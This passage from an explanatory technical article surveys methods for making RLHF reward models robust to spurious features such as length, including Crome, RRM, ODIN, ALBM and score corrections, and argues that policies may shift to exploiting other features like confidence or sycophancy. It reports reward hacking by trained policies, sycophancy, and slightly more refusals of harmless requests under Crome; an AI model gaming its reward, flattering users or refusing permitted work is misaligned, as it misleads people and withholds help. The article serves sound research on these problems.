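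Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that makes ties from responses written for other prompts but does not edit causal attributes. The table gives accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench for Bradley-Terry models built on Gemma-2-9B:

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
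| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome's advantage over RRM comes mostly from safety. To measure sensitivity to spurious features, they used reWordBench, which alters text without changing its meaning, for instance by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But relative to RewardBench, accuracy fell by 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, which is a small difference. Much of Crome's lead on altered text therefore reflects its higher accuracy in general. (These comparisons used a version of the reward model that reads both answers together.)

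Adding neutral pairs to Crome's causal edits raised average accuracy on both benchmarks in all four of the ways the team tried. The team also proves that causal edits alone are enough for an idealised model to recover the causal features, with an error that grows only slowly as the number of spurious features rises. But the proof assumes that changing a causal attribute does not change any spurious one. That assumption fails when better explanations are also longer, and the neutral pairs then have to separate quality from length.

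### When an edit to style changes quality

If shortening an answer also removes a useful step, the two versions are not equally good and the tie label is wrong. Continuing the DPO example, suppose the longer version in every tie is one unit longer and half a unit better:

| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on length, exact ties | Weight on length, faulty ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
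| 9 | 0.004 | −0.09 |

The faulty labels imply that one extra unit of length cancels half a unit of quality, so the model learns to penalise length. Adding exact ties moves the weight on length closer to zero, but adding faulty ties moves it closer to −0.11, which is as large as the original error.

The tests in *Selective Tie Learning* avoid this problem because a formula determines each hotel's quality and software can delete emojis without changing the words. On ordinary text, choosing ties by margin could make the problem worse. A large margin may mean that the model has a strong spurious preference, or that the edit damaged the answer and the model correctly scored it lower. The rule doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it could select the faulty ties first. Crome's filter carries a similar risk because it counts a correct preference between two supposedly equal answers as an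 error. Selection does reduce the number of ties to a few hundred, which people could check by hand.

Srivastava and colleagues tried two kinds of neutral pair that require rewriting. One pairs an answer with a paraphrase of itself, but paraphrasing can accidentally change the content. The other rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one in content while keeping its own style. This second method matches content imperfectly and misses spurious features that change along with quality. It still scored highest on reWordBench, while the method using unrelated questions scored highest on RewardBench.

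Using an unrelated question avoids the rewriting but does not guarantee a true tie, because two answers can both be irrelevant while only one contains dangerous instructions. Labelling them as equal then weakens a preference the model should keep. Moya and colleagues raise a related concern about RRM: its tied answers may differ in causal features, so training on them may also change the causal weights. Crome's large gain on safety suggests that its causal pairs more than offset any such damage to safety, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

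### Changing the model or its scores

Some methods separate length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN (2024) trains one output to correlate with length and a second, for quality, to be uncorrelated with it, then discards the length output. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, which surveys 30 works on such remedies, this brought the correlation between quality score and length close to zero and largely preserved accuracy in predicting preferences. In ODIN's original tests, policies trained on the quality output scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model when their responses were equally long.

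Later comparisons were less favourable to ODIN. In one, a judge preferred ODIN's policy in 28% of cases and the ordinary policy in 31%, though ODIN's answers were also shorter. In another, ODIN's policy had a win rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary policy. But in that comparison ODIN's policy ended up worse than the model it started from, so the training run may have failed.

Some questions call for a detailed answer, so length sometimes matters. Instead of discarding the length output, ALBM, from 2025, learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. A judge preferred the resulting policy in 37% of cases and the ordinary policy in 28%. The resulting policy's answers averaged 228 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 261 for the ordinary policy.

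Another approach trains the reward model's internal representation to have the same distribution for different groups of responses, for example long and short ones. This condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because the two groups can have the same distribution even if padding changes the score of each response. The survey reports that one version of this approach reduced accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 percentage points, although a failed training run could again be the reason.

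Engineers can also correct a finished reward model's scores. One method fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward, then subtracts it. The method assumes that the true reward is unrelated to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested it on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

The curve combines how reward varies with length between answers to one prompt and how it varies between prompts that call for long and short answers. A policy, however, chooses between answers to the same prompt. Within each prompt, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers on general questions after the correction, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On maths questions, the same four favoured longer answers more strongly than before. When the researchers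 used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, the correction improved the chosen answers to general questions for two models and made them worse for two others. It also reduced one model's accuracy on maths by 3.6 percentage points.

They also retested Fein and colleagues' method, which removes the direction that represents length from a reward model's internal vectors. It improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the corrected model's choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected model's.

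### When optimisation moves to another feature

Any of these methods might remove a spurious feature and still produce a worse policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that the policy will optimize for whatever rewarded features remain, including other spurious ones correlated with the one removed.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a weight of 0.4 to both length and expressed confidence. The reference policy's answers follow a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 in each feature, and $\beta = 1$. RLHF then raises average confidence by 0.4, plus 0.4 times the correlation between confidence and length in the reference policy's answers. Removing length from the reward removes the second part:

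| Correlation between length and confidence | Rise in confidence with length rewarded | Rise after removing length |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the top row, longer answers tend to hedge more, so the reward for length had been limiting the rise in confidence. Removing that reward doubles the rise, although the reward model's weight on confidence has not changed.

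The outcome of the correction depends on a correlation in the reference policy's answers, which a test on a fixed set of other responses may not reveal. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this by constructing four reference policies for which every score computed on the fixed test set is identical, even if the tester knows the true reward of each response in it. The same correction improves the true reward with two of the policies and lowers it with the other two. In each pair, it shifts another spurious feature with one policy but not with the other. The theorem does not show how common such cases are. A second theorem shows that a tester can distinguish the four outcomes by comparing the policies trained before and after the correction, provided the tester measures true reward and every relevant spurious feature.

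For evidence, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning on the scores of a Skywork reward model minus a penalty for length. They did four runs at each of three penalty strengths:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of stating more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
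| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so an engineer who checked only length and that benchmark would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which means the penalty caused the damage.

It is less clear that a shift towards confidence caused the damage, because stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The penalty may have stopped the policy from writing things that helped it find the answer, and the higher confidence may have been a side effect. The taxonomy in *Reward Bias Substitution* doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it counts any fall in true reward as substitution if another spurious feature also changed. The reward model may also have been a poor candidate for a length penalty,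 because it already penalised padding in Fein and colleagues' experiment with padded maths solutions.

Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, although a length penalty could have favoured it too. In 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. A correlation between two features therefore does not mean that optimisation will shift from one to the other.

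### Testing the remedies for substitution

Of the 30 works in the survey, five had at least one setting in which the true reward fell. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other spurious features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13, including an information-theoretic method from 2026, did not isolate or measure the effect on true reward.

The standard for a clean success is strict because every other spurious feature must stay the same, apart from measurement error. The bottom row of the confidence table would not meet it, even though removing length also reduced an unwanted rise in confidence. The survey's result therefore shows that evidence is missing, not that the methods usually fail.

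*Selective Tie Learning* tests how well models rank pairs, not what policies write, so its results do not address the objection. But its theory shows how one spurious feature could start to replace another during reward learning. When ties reduce the weight on length, DPO refits the other weights to the ordinary pairs. In the two-feature example, this raised the weight on quality, but a confident tone would also gain weight if it predicted the winner and the ties did not vary it. The hotel ties vary all seven spurious details together, so no known spurious feature is left to take over. The emoji ties vary only the diamonds, and the safe responses may share other patterns that the model could use instead.

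Crome's neutral pairs vary whatever differs between two answers, so they should leave the reward model fewer spurious features to switch to than a correction for length alone. When Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 answers, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the other model's in 22%, with ties in the rest. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that policies trained with Crome wrote slightly shorter answers, and that best-of-N selection with it led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. Neither paper reports how Crome affects a policy's confidence or sycophancy, so substitution towards those features remains possible.

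ODIN and the length corrections are more exposed because they target a single feature. ALBM keeps length where it is useful, which reduces the risk of overcorrection but does not stop optimisation from exploiting confidence or flattery instead. A 2026 method finds many misleading features at once using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. It improved results in every combination of model and dataset tested, but it can find only the features that the autoencoder learned.

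For any of these methods, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends optimising at least two different reference policies against the corrected reward and measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of their responses. This can detect substitution only towards the features measured.
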